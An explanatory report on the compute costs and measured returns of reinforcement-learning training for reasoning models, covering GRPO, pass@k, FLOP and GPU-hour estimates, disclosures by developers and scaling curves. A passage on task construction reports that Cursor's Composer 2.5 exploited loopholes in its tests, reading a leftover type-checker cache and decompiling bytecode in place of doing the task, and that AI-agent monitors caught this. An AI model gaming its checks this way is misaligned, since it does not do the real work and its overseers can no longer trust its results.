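# The cost of training language models to reason, and whether the gains in robustness justify it

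## What is reasoning-oriented training, and what is it supposed to improve?

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Reasoning-oriented training is a late stage in building the model that teaches it to write out its working before it answers. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and the working it writes is called a reasoning trace. On a hard problem, the trace can run to thousands of tokens.

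Reasoning-oriented training takes chips and time, and the long traces the model then produces take more computation to generate than short answers would. Developers expect better results on problems that take several steps, above all in mathematics, science and programming. Some also expect the model to be more robust, meaning that it still performs well when a problem is oddly worded or unlike anything in its training data. The evidence for better results on multi-step problems is strong. Robustness is much harder to establish, partly because people use the same test scores to argue for both claims.

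### The training pipeline

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model predicts each next token in a huge text collection, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more likely. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for the best-documented reasoning model, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Those tokens included a good deal of mathematics and code, which the later stages could build on. That foundation seems to matter, since Lambert reports in *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning for reasoning only became workable with models from about 2024 onwards.

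Strictly, a base model is the model that pretraining produces. In experiments on reasoning, the term often means whatever model the reasoning-oriented training started from, which may already have had other training.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. The method is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is small and carefully chosen. SFT turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. The quality of the examples limits the result, however, and DeepSeek-AI argues that human-written solutions tend to leave out the reflection and checking needed to solve a problem.

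Many developers then tune the model to human preferences. A second network, the reward model, learns from people's judgements which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. But the reward model can be wrong. In one DeepSeek-AI training run, scores from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on competition programming fell.

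Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, replaces the scorer with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem, and a program compares its final answer with a known one or runs its code against tests. The method therefore works only on problems that a program can check. DeepSeek-AI's training set had 26,000 mathematics questions, along with programming tasks, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. It contained no mathematical proofs, because their correctness was too hard to determine.

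Real pipelines do not always follow this order. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by going straight from pretraining to RLVR. It reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To train DeepSeek-R1, the company used SFT on a few thousand readable traces, then RLVR, then SFT on about 800,000 examples, and then a second round of reinforcement learning that combined automatic checks with reward models.

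### One training step

Most RLVR systems use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes, and many others use a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to the older PPO that uses fewer computing resources. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO does without this network by comparing the model's attempts with one another.

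For example, the model might be given a question with a known answer, such as the sum of the primes below 20, which is 77. It generates a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. If there are four rollouts and only the first ends in 77, the checker returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, which gives +0.75 for the correct one and −0.25 for each of the others.

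The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the first rollout's tokens more likely in that context and the other three rollouts' tokens less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can improve the training objective by shifting these probabilities. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

The standard formula divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

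$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. In the example the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula with rewards of 0 or 1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single success among sixteen rollouts gets an advantage of about 3.9, whereas each success gets 1 when half the rollouts succeed. In practice the choice of scaling seems to matter little. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried scaling by the group,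 by the whole batch and not at all, and the three performed about equally well.

If all four rollouts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and Lambert lists several developers who keep only prompts that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

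The other consequence is that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, and the intermediate steps are not graded separately. If a rollout contains a mistake, a correction and then the right answer, the update makes all of it more likely. Habits that tend to precede right answers therefore become more common, even if no one has demonstrated them. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training.

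This training requires many attempts, called rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

### Distillation and prompting

Once a strong reasoning model exists, developers can also use it to train others, a method called reasoning distillation. A developer has the strong model solve a large set of problems, discards the wrong solutions, and runs SFT on another model with the remaining traces. DeepSeek-AI used its 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which involved reasoning, to fine-tune six smaller open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

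In distillation, a student model imitates text that another model, the teacher, wrote, and it gets a target for every token. In RLVR, a model works only from its own attempts and gets a single number for each, but it learns from its failures as well as its successes. Distillation also requires that someone has already paid to train the teacher. Both methods count as reasoning-oriented training, and a model can be trained with both.

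Prompting a model to think step by step differs from reasoning-oriented training because it changes no parameters. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces the technique to a May 2022 paper and describes o1 as a specialised extension of it. The prompt helps ordinary models, but Epoch AI, a research group, observes that for models like the original GPT-4 the returns diminished sharply as the chains of reasoning grew longer, and that reinforcement learning on outcomes did much better. The prompt still matters as a baseline. If the base model has to answer at once while the reasoning model can write as much as it likes, some of the measured gain may be achievable with the prompt alone.

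### Where the method came from

The current wave of reasoning-oriented training began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also showed that accuracy rose smoothly as it used more compute for reinforcement learning and as it let the model reason for longer. It hid the raw reasoning traces from users.

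DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with a published training method and models that anyone could download. The later journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the same examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its training. This comparison isolates the effect of training better than OpenAI's does, because it follows one model through one stage.

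The method is now routine. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls reasoning models a standard part of new releases and cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, whose three sizes each offer five or six settings for reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists reinforcement learning beside pretraining and alignment as a foundation of that model. In the November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) named RLVR, SFT and preference tuning as the three basic methods applied after pretraining. Commercial training now combines automatic checks with other kinds of reward and practice in using tools, so researchers can rarely compare a leading commercial model with an otherwise identical model that skipped this stage. Open models allow that comparison, and most of the controlled evidence comes from them.

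### Measuring success: pass@1, pass@k and coverage

Because a model's output is partly random, it may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt. Evaluators usually estimate it by averaging over many: DeepSeek-AI took 64 attempts at each AIME problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If an evaluator draws $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the usual estimate for that problem is

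$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are wrong. For the four rollouts above, one of which succeeded, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is 0.5 and pass@4 is 1.

Coverage is pass@k at a large $k$, used to measure the range of problems a model can solve at all. It can differ widely from pass@1. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while another has a 25% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first has the higher pass@1, 50% against 25%, but with sixteen attempts it stays at 50% while the second reaches 99%. A training stage could turn the second kind of model into the first, and someone who measured only pass@1 would miss the loss of coverage. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR does something like this or adds new abilities.

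High coverage is of limited use if the user cannot tell which of the sixteen answers is right. A unit test or a proof checker can identify the right one. Without such a check, the user can take a majority vote, which raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. However, a vote helps only when the right answer is the most frequent one.

### Three different claims

When a developer reports that training made a model better at reasoning, it may mean any of three things.

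Improvement may mean that the model is more accurate on the kind of task it trained on. Khatri and colleagues measured this strictly, by testing on 1,000 problems held out at random from their training collection. The AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-Zero are nearly as direct a measure, because its training included competition mathematics.

The claim may instead be about robustness, meaning how little performance falls when someone rewords a task, adds a distraction or otherwise alters it. A higher score on the altered task is not enough to show greater robustness. Suppose a base model scores 40% on the original problems and 30% on altered versions, while a reasoning model scores 70% and 55%. The reasoning model scores 25 points higher on the altered problems, but its score drops by 15 points, compared with 10 for the base model. As a proportion of the original score, its drop is slightly smaller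 (21% compared with 25%). Which model counts as more robust depends on the measure, so a claim of robustness needs to include the measure used.

OpenAI claimed robustness for its first reasoning models. On one test of resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. But OpenAI had also taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, so the scores don't isolate the effect of general reasoning training. DeepSeek-AI found that DeepSeek-R1 was sensitive to the form of the prompt, and that putting a few worked examples before a question consistently made its results worse.

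The broadest claim for reasoning-oriented training is that it transfers, meaning that it changes performance on kinds of task that were absent from the training. Transfer is more impressive when those tasks differ more from the training tasks. *DeepSeekMath* trained a model by reinforcement learning on questions related to two English-language mathematics benchmarks and counted every other benchmark as out of domain. On one of these, a Chinese mathematics test, the score rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. Because both the training and the test were in mathematics, a gain in legal analysis or in following a long set of instructions would be stronger evidence of a general skill.

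Transfer can also be negative. Training can reduce performance on other tasks, which is called forgetting, and an average over many benchmarks can hide the loss. Between two intermediate versions of DeepSeek-R1, the first round of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. It barely changed the score on a test of following format instructions, from 71.7 to 72.0, and lowered the score on a test in which another model judges open-ended answers from 77.0 to 73.2. Guo and colleagues concluded that this kind of training considerably improves reasoning but has limited influence on benchmarks of user preference.

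### What a gain has to beat

Any gain from reasoning-oriented training, however large, should be compared with what the best alternative would have achieved at the same cost. The compute could have gone into longer pretraining, a bigger model or a set of distilled traces, each of which would also have produced some improvement. The comparison matters even where the reasoning stage is small next to pretraining, as it was for DeepSeek-R1.

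Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. A model that writes thousands of tokens has an advantage over a base model that writes a hundred, so a fair test would let the base model use the same number, for instance through repeated attempts and a vote. OpenAI's results allow a rough comparison. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems with one attempt and 13.4% with a vote among 64, while o1 solved 74.4% with one attempt. Voting closed only a small part of the gap, though GPT-4o may differ in other ways from the model that o1 started from. Voting would help more on easier problems, which an ordinary model already solves fairly often.

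How much a gain is worth also depends on which of the three claims it supports. A company that only wants to solve competition mathematics needs accuracy on the trained task, and can compare the price with that of any other specialist system. Users of a general assistant will mostly ask about other things, so they benefit from training through robustness and transfer, and that benefit is reduced by whatever the model forgot.

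## How much compute does the training use?

The compute used in a reinforcement learning run depends mainly on the size of the model and the number and length of the rollouts. Developers seldom publish a total, but they often publish enough of these details for outsiders to estimate it. When developers do publish a total, outsiders can use the same arithmetic to check whether it is plausible.

### Counting the operations

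Researchers measure compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. To produce one token, a model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with $N$ active parameters needs about $2N$ FLOPs per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for each token, because the token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

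Training on a token costs about three times as much as generating it. The model processes the token once, for another $2N$, and the algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how a change in each parameter would have affected the result. The backward pass takes about $4N$, because it computes gradients for the parameters and also for the intermediate values that connect one layer to the next. The sum, $6N$, is the rule of thumb that Epoch AI uses for reasoning models. In RLVR the model has to generate every token before it can train on it, so a run that produces $T$ tokens needs about

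$$C \approx 2NT + 6NT = 8NT$$

A run of 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, produces 1.64 million rollouts. If they average 4,000 tokens, the run produces about 6.6 billion tokens. A model with 14 billion parameters, all active, needs about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs to generate them and $5.5 \times 10^{20}$ to train on them, or roughly $7 \times 10^{20}$ in total.

Pretraining uses far more compute than the reinforcement learning. Pretraining the same model on 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from, would take about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, and the reinforcement learning would add 0.06% to that.

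Real runs use somewhat more compute than $8NT$. If the training penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, the copy must also process each token, which adds $2N$ per token. Generating rollouts for questions that turn out to be too easy or too hard to learn from also uses compute. If the developer discards half the questions for this reason, each useful token takes $4N$ to generate instead of $2N$.

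The formula also leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. The compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so it adds little at 4,000 tokens but a good deal at 100,000. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reduced this compute in *DeepSeek-V3.2* by letting each token attend to only 2,048 selected earlier tokens.

Rollout length has become important because developers now train models to carry out long tasks with tools. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that its training rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. Composer 2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so by the $8NT$ rule a single rollout of 200,000 tokens would take about $5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, more than 100 times as many as a rollout in the example above.

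### Why the share of the money is larger

Developers pay for chips by the hour, however much arithmetic the chips do. Reinforcement learning has lower utilisation than pretraining, meaning it achieves a smaller fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed.

In pretraining the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel. In generation the model must finish each token before starting the next, and the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again each time. Generating many rollouts at once lets them share each fetch, but the chips still spend much of their time waiting for memory. Rollouts also vary in length, and in a simple set-up the machines that finish early stand idle until the longest rollout is done. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one remedy, in which separate groups of machines generate and train at the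 same time, and the generating machines can switch to newly updated parameters in the middle of a rollout.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning their main text gives 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%. Outsiders evidently have little to go on here. With utilisation written as $u$ and the number of FLOPs as $F$, the two stages compare in cost as

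$$\frac{\text{cost}_{\text{RL}}}{\text{cost}_{\text{pretraining}}} = \frac{F_{\text{RL}}}{F_{\text{pretraining}}} \times \frac{u_{\text{pretraining}}}{u_{\text{RL}}}$$

provided that both use the same chips at the same price. At 25% for pretraining and 10% for reinforcement learning, the last factor is 2.5. On H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections, the example run would then take about 2,100 GPU-hours and cost $4,100 at $2 an hour. Pretraining would take 1.4 million GPU-hours and cost $2.8 million. The reinforcement learning would account for 0.15% of the pretraining bill, compared with 0.06% of the FLOPs. With the range in the appendix, the factor could be anything from 1.5 to 35.

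A percentage of "training compute" can mean quite different things, depending on whether the developer counted FLOPs, GPU-hours or dollars. In many announcements, the developer doesn't say which.

### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek-AI put the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at about 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain its base model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $200,000. The figure covers one successful run of reinforcement learning, and does not include any earlier attempts or the later stages that produced DeepSeek-R1.

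The published details allow a check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million rollouts. Assuming they averaged 10,000 tokens, the run needed about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, around 0.5% of the $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ used for pretraining. At full speed, 100,000 H800 GPU-hours would supply $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs in 16-bit arithmetic, so the implied utilisation is between 4% and 5%. This is low but within the range in Denain and Wu's appendix. It would also mean that the run's compute, as a share of pretraining compute, was nearly eight times as large in GPU-hours as in FLOPs.

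Outsiders had guessed much higher before DeepSeek-AI disclosed its figure. Epoch AI cited an estimate by Ege Erdil that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, generated 2 trillion tokens, and cost about $1 million, or 20% as much as pretraining. Two trillion tokens over 5.3 million rollouts would average more than 370,000 tokens per rollout. The estimate was for DeepSeek-R1, which had further training beyond DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in cost. The error matters because guesses about OpenAI's models also started from this estimate.

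Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model from 2025, took more chip time but equalled a smaller share of pretraining compute. It used about 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, which Epoch AI converted to about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs by assuming 30% utilisation. That is under 1% of the pretraining compute of the original base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At 5–20% utilisation, the total would be between $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. The share is small mainly because Llama 3.1 405B took so much compute to pretrain: $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

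The 140,000 hours also exclude the training of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek-AI paid for. Nvidia fine-tuned its model on R1's reasoning traces before the reinforcement learning. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a more extreme case. It has 14 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning lasted 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Assuming 10,000 tokens per rollout, Epoch AI estimated that this took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, less than 0.01% of the compute used in pretraining. Including the compute for generating the rollouts would raise the estimate to about $5 \times 10^{19}$. But Microsoft had first trained the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, so the estimate doesn't show how much compute it would take to reach the same level without a teacher model.

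OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train its reasoning models, only a ratio between two of them. At the launch of o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute that put the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not say which stages of training the chart counted. Epoch AI argues that it almost certainly counted reasoning training alone, because the chart includes an early version of o1 that scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little compute in total, including pretraining, could hardly have solved any of the problems. The argument is convincing, but o1's reasoning compute is unknown, so the ratio does not give an absolute figure for o3.

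DeepSeek-AI was spending more by December 2025, when *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. The paper attributes open models' weakness on hard tasks partly to too little investment in post-training. If the pretraining cost is that of the original DeepSeek-V3, 10% would be about 270,000 GPU-hours, two to three times the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

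This budget covers more than RLVR, however. DeepSeek-AI first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and tool use. The specialists generated training data for the final model, which DeepSeek-AI then trained with thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps combined reasoning tasks with general tasks, whose answers another language model graded against written criteria. The company does not break down the 10%, so the amount of compute used for reasoning alone is unknown.

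Cursor reported a much higher share in early 2026. According to Digital Applied, a marketing company that covered the release of Composer 1.5, Cursor used the same pretrained model as for Composer 1 but scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold, so that post-training took more compute than pretraining. If Cursor measured compute in GPU-hours, post-training might still have used fewer FLOPs than pretraining, because GPU utilisation is low during reinforcement learning.

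The next generation, Composer 2.5, apparently went further. It dates from May 2026 and starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* describes a launch graphic in which about 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning. Taken literally, this means Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot's pretraining. But not all of the 85% is reasoning-oriented training. For Composer 2, which had the same base model, Cursor continued pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, before it began reinforcement learning. Cursor also describes continued pretraining for Composer 2.5, and it has not published how much compute each part used.

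### Has reasoning training caught up with pretraining?

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that reasoning training would reach the size of the largest training runs within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as the step from o1 to o3 suggested. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year, and reasoning models might improve more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on reasoning training but were working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

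The forecast relied on the high estimate for DeepSeek-R1, $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. The largest runs use $10^{26}$, about 170 times as much, so reaching that level would take a little over two tenfold increases. Starting from $1.6 \times 10^{22}$, the rough figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it would take nearly four, or between 11 and 19 months at the forecast pace, even if the largest runs stopped growing. OpenAI may have started from a higher level than DeepSeek-AI, in which case the lower starting figure matters less for its models.

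DeepSeek-AI's later publications point to slower growth. Its reported share rose from 3.75% in January 2025 to more than 10% in December. The December figure includes more kinds of training, so the like-for-like increase may have been smaller. Unless the true December share was far above 10%, the share grew much more slowly than tenfold every few months.

Cursor's post-training did come to use more compute than pretraining, but its case differs from the one in the forecast because Cursor reused a base model from one version to the next and kept adding training on top. Post-training's share of compute rises with every version under this approach, even if the amounts are modest by the standards of the largest laboratories, and it can fall again when the company pretrains a new model. When Composer 2.5 launched, Cursor was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using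 ten times as much total compute.

The best recent evidence about the leading laboratories comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a figure on 4 December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, some of them considerably fewer. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that he later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter there, noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

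So in most of these models, reinforcement learning used fewer FLOPs than the largest complete training runs of early 2025, and far fewer than many more months of tenfold growth would have produced. This comparison doesn't show how each model's total compute was divided between the training stages, and reinforcement learning's share of the cost could be larger than its share of the FLOPs. If a model took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs of pretraining at 25% utilisation and $2 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning at 5%, reinforcement learning would account for 29% of the FLOPs and two-thirds of the cost.

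Anthropic's other published measurements do not show how much compute the training uses either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's pretraining loss over time. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and reinforcement learning does not affect it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, which shows how much can change after pretraining (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The scores are given without the amount of compute used after pretraining, so nobody outside the company can tell how much compute the ten-point gain took.

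In September 2026, Anthropic also began to report how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that, for one week in July, safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute and research by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure separates reinforcement learning from pretraining. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing even an upper limit would weaken Anthropic's competitive position, IT之家 reports.

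### Costs outside the final run

All the shares above compare one part of a model's training with another. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and models that they never release, and together these cost more than the final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs, including pretraining, accounted for 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. They found that the share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing on the stock exchange.

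The estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model whose training cost is uncertain. Without its video models, the company's share would be about 12%, although the researchers could not remove the research costs of those models from the total. The figures are also shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOPs would be higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

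If reinforcement learning has the same overhead as everything else, its full cost is between four and ten times that of the final run. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that would be roughly $0.9 million to $2.1 million instead of $200,000. The actual overhead is unknown. It could well have been higher in 2024 and 2025, when the method was new and developers had to find out by trial which problems, rewards and settings worked. Epoch AI raised this possibility in its forecast, and noted that even the relatively open developers had published nothing about their research costs. In an academic study of how reinforcement learning scales, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, four times as many as the final run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

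Much of this spending benefits later companies, which can skip part of the search once another company has shown which ideas work. Denain and Wu suggest that this may explain MiniMax's higher share for final runs, but they do not claim to have shown it, because they have only three companies and Z.ai does not fit the pattern. Cheaper research would not help much if final runs keep growing. Lambert warned in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, and compared this to pretraining at the start of 2023.

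Developers also have to build the tasks. A mathematics question needs only a known answer and a simple checker, but a programming task needs an environment: a codebase, an isolated machine where the model can run commands, and tests to check whether its code works. DeepSeek-AI generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to train DeepSeek-V3.2 to use tools.

Training with more compute requires more tasks. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice. Under that rule, even the small example run at the start of this section, with 200 steps of 512 problems, would need 102,400 different problems. Tasks also become too easy as the model improves. Cursor found that Composer came to solve most of its training problems during the run, so the company selected and created harder ones as training continued. Composer 2.5 trained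 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

Cursor makes some of these tasks by having a model remove a feature from a working codebase that has a large set of tests, without breaking the rest of the code. The model in training then has to put the feature back, and the existing tests check whether it has succeeded. No human has to write a problem or a solution, which keeps the cost per task low.

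But automatic construction leaves loopholes, and a better model finds more of them. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. A test that checks only the result rewards these shortcuts as much as honest work, so the training would make them more common. Cursor found the problems by using monitoring tools that rely on AI agents, which require additional compute that grows with the number of rollouts.

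Models now also do part of the construction work. On the page for its *Composer* models, Cursor describes a system in which earlier versions set up environments for later ones and verify that they run. This replaces engineers' time with compute and moves some of the expense from wages to the research budget. DeepSeek-AI and Cursor report the number of tasks, or how fast it has grown, but not what the tasks cost. Every share of training compute in this section therefore excludes the cost of building and maintaining them. The shares also exclude the cost of answering users once the model is in service.

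## How much does each further increase in training compute buy?

Developers have been raising the compute they put into reinforcement learning. To judge whether the next increase is worthwhile, they need a curve that relates compute to performance. Pretraining has had such curves for years. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes how a model's error in predicting text falls along a power law as compute grows, a trend that early research followed over eight orders of magnitude. The curves for reinforcement learning are newer and less standard. They usually track the share of problems solved, which cannot rise above 100%, and the best-documented run covers less than two orders of magnitude of compute.

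### A curve that flattens out

That run comes from Khatri and colleagues. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, they describe the gain from reinforcement learning as

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and $R_C$ is the model's pass rate at that point. $R_0$ is its pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. Well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about $2^B$.

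An example with round numbers shows how quickly the returns fall. Suppose a model starts at $R_0 = 0.35$ and has a ceiling of $A = 0.61$, with $B = 1$ and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Points gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0% | |
| 2,000 | 48.0% | 13.0 |
| 4,000 | 52.3% | 4.3 |
| 8,000 | 55.8% | 3.5 |
| 16,000 | 58.1% | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 60.5% | 2.4 |

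Over the first 2,000 GPU-hours, each point of improvement takes about 150 GPU-hours. Going from 16,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds about 2.4 points, so each point takes roughly 35,000 GPU-hours.

The real curves came from a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. In most of the experiments, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 53,000 mathematics problems. They tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe they call ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

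For the long run, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.70. According to that curve, the model had made about two-thirds of its total gain by 16,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The later hours therefore added far more than in the illustrative example, but almost no gain remained by the end.

The forecast depends on the choice of curve as well as the data. A power law fitted to the same run predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% when the researchers left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and 74% when they left out the first 5,000. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% in both cases. A developer relying on the power law would have expected large gains from further training when hardly any remained.

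### What raises the ceiling

Some design choices change the ceiling, while others only change how fast the model approaches it. The way a recipe averages the training loss mostly affects speed, as does generating rollouts and training at the same time. The loss function and numerical precision can both change the ceiling. Precision matters because the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely reduces this mismatch, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe.

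When Khatri and colleagues started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, nearly all the versions reached similar ceilings, within the margin of error of 0.02. Even removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and a choice that raises it in one recipe may have no effect in another.

Allowing longer rollouts had a clearer effect. Raising the limit from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also raised $C_{\text{mid}}$ from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. Larger batches similarly raised the ceiling but slowed progress towards it. If both recipes start from a pass rate of 35%, the fitted curves put a batch size of 768 about 6 points ahead of a batch size of 2,048 at 16,000 GPU-hours, and the larger batch overtakes it at around 35,000 GPU-hours. A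 developer relying on a short trial would have picked the wrong recipe for a long run, unless they had extrapolated the curves.

Using a larger model helped most. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, had a ceiling of 0.71 and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model.

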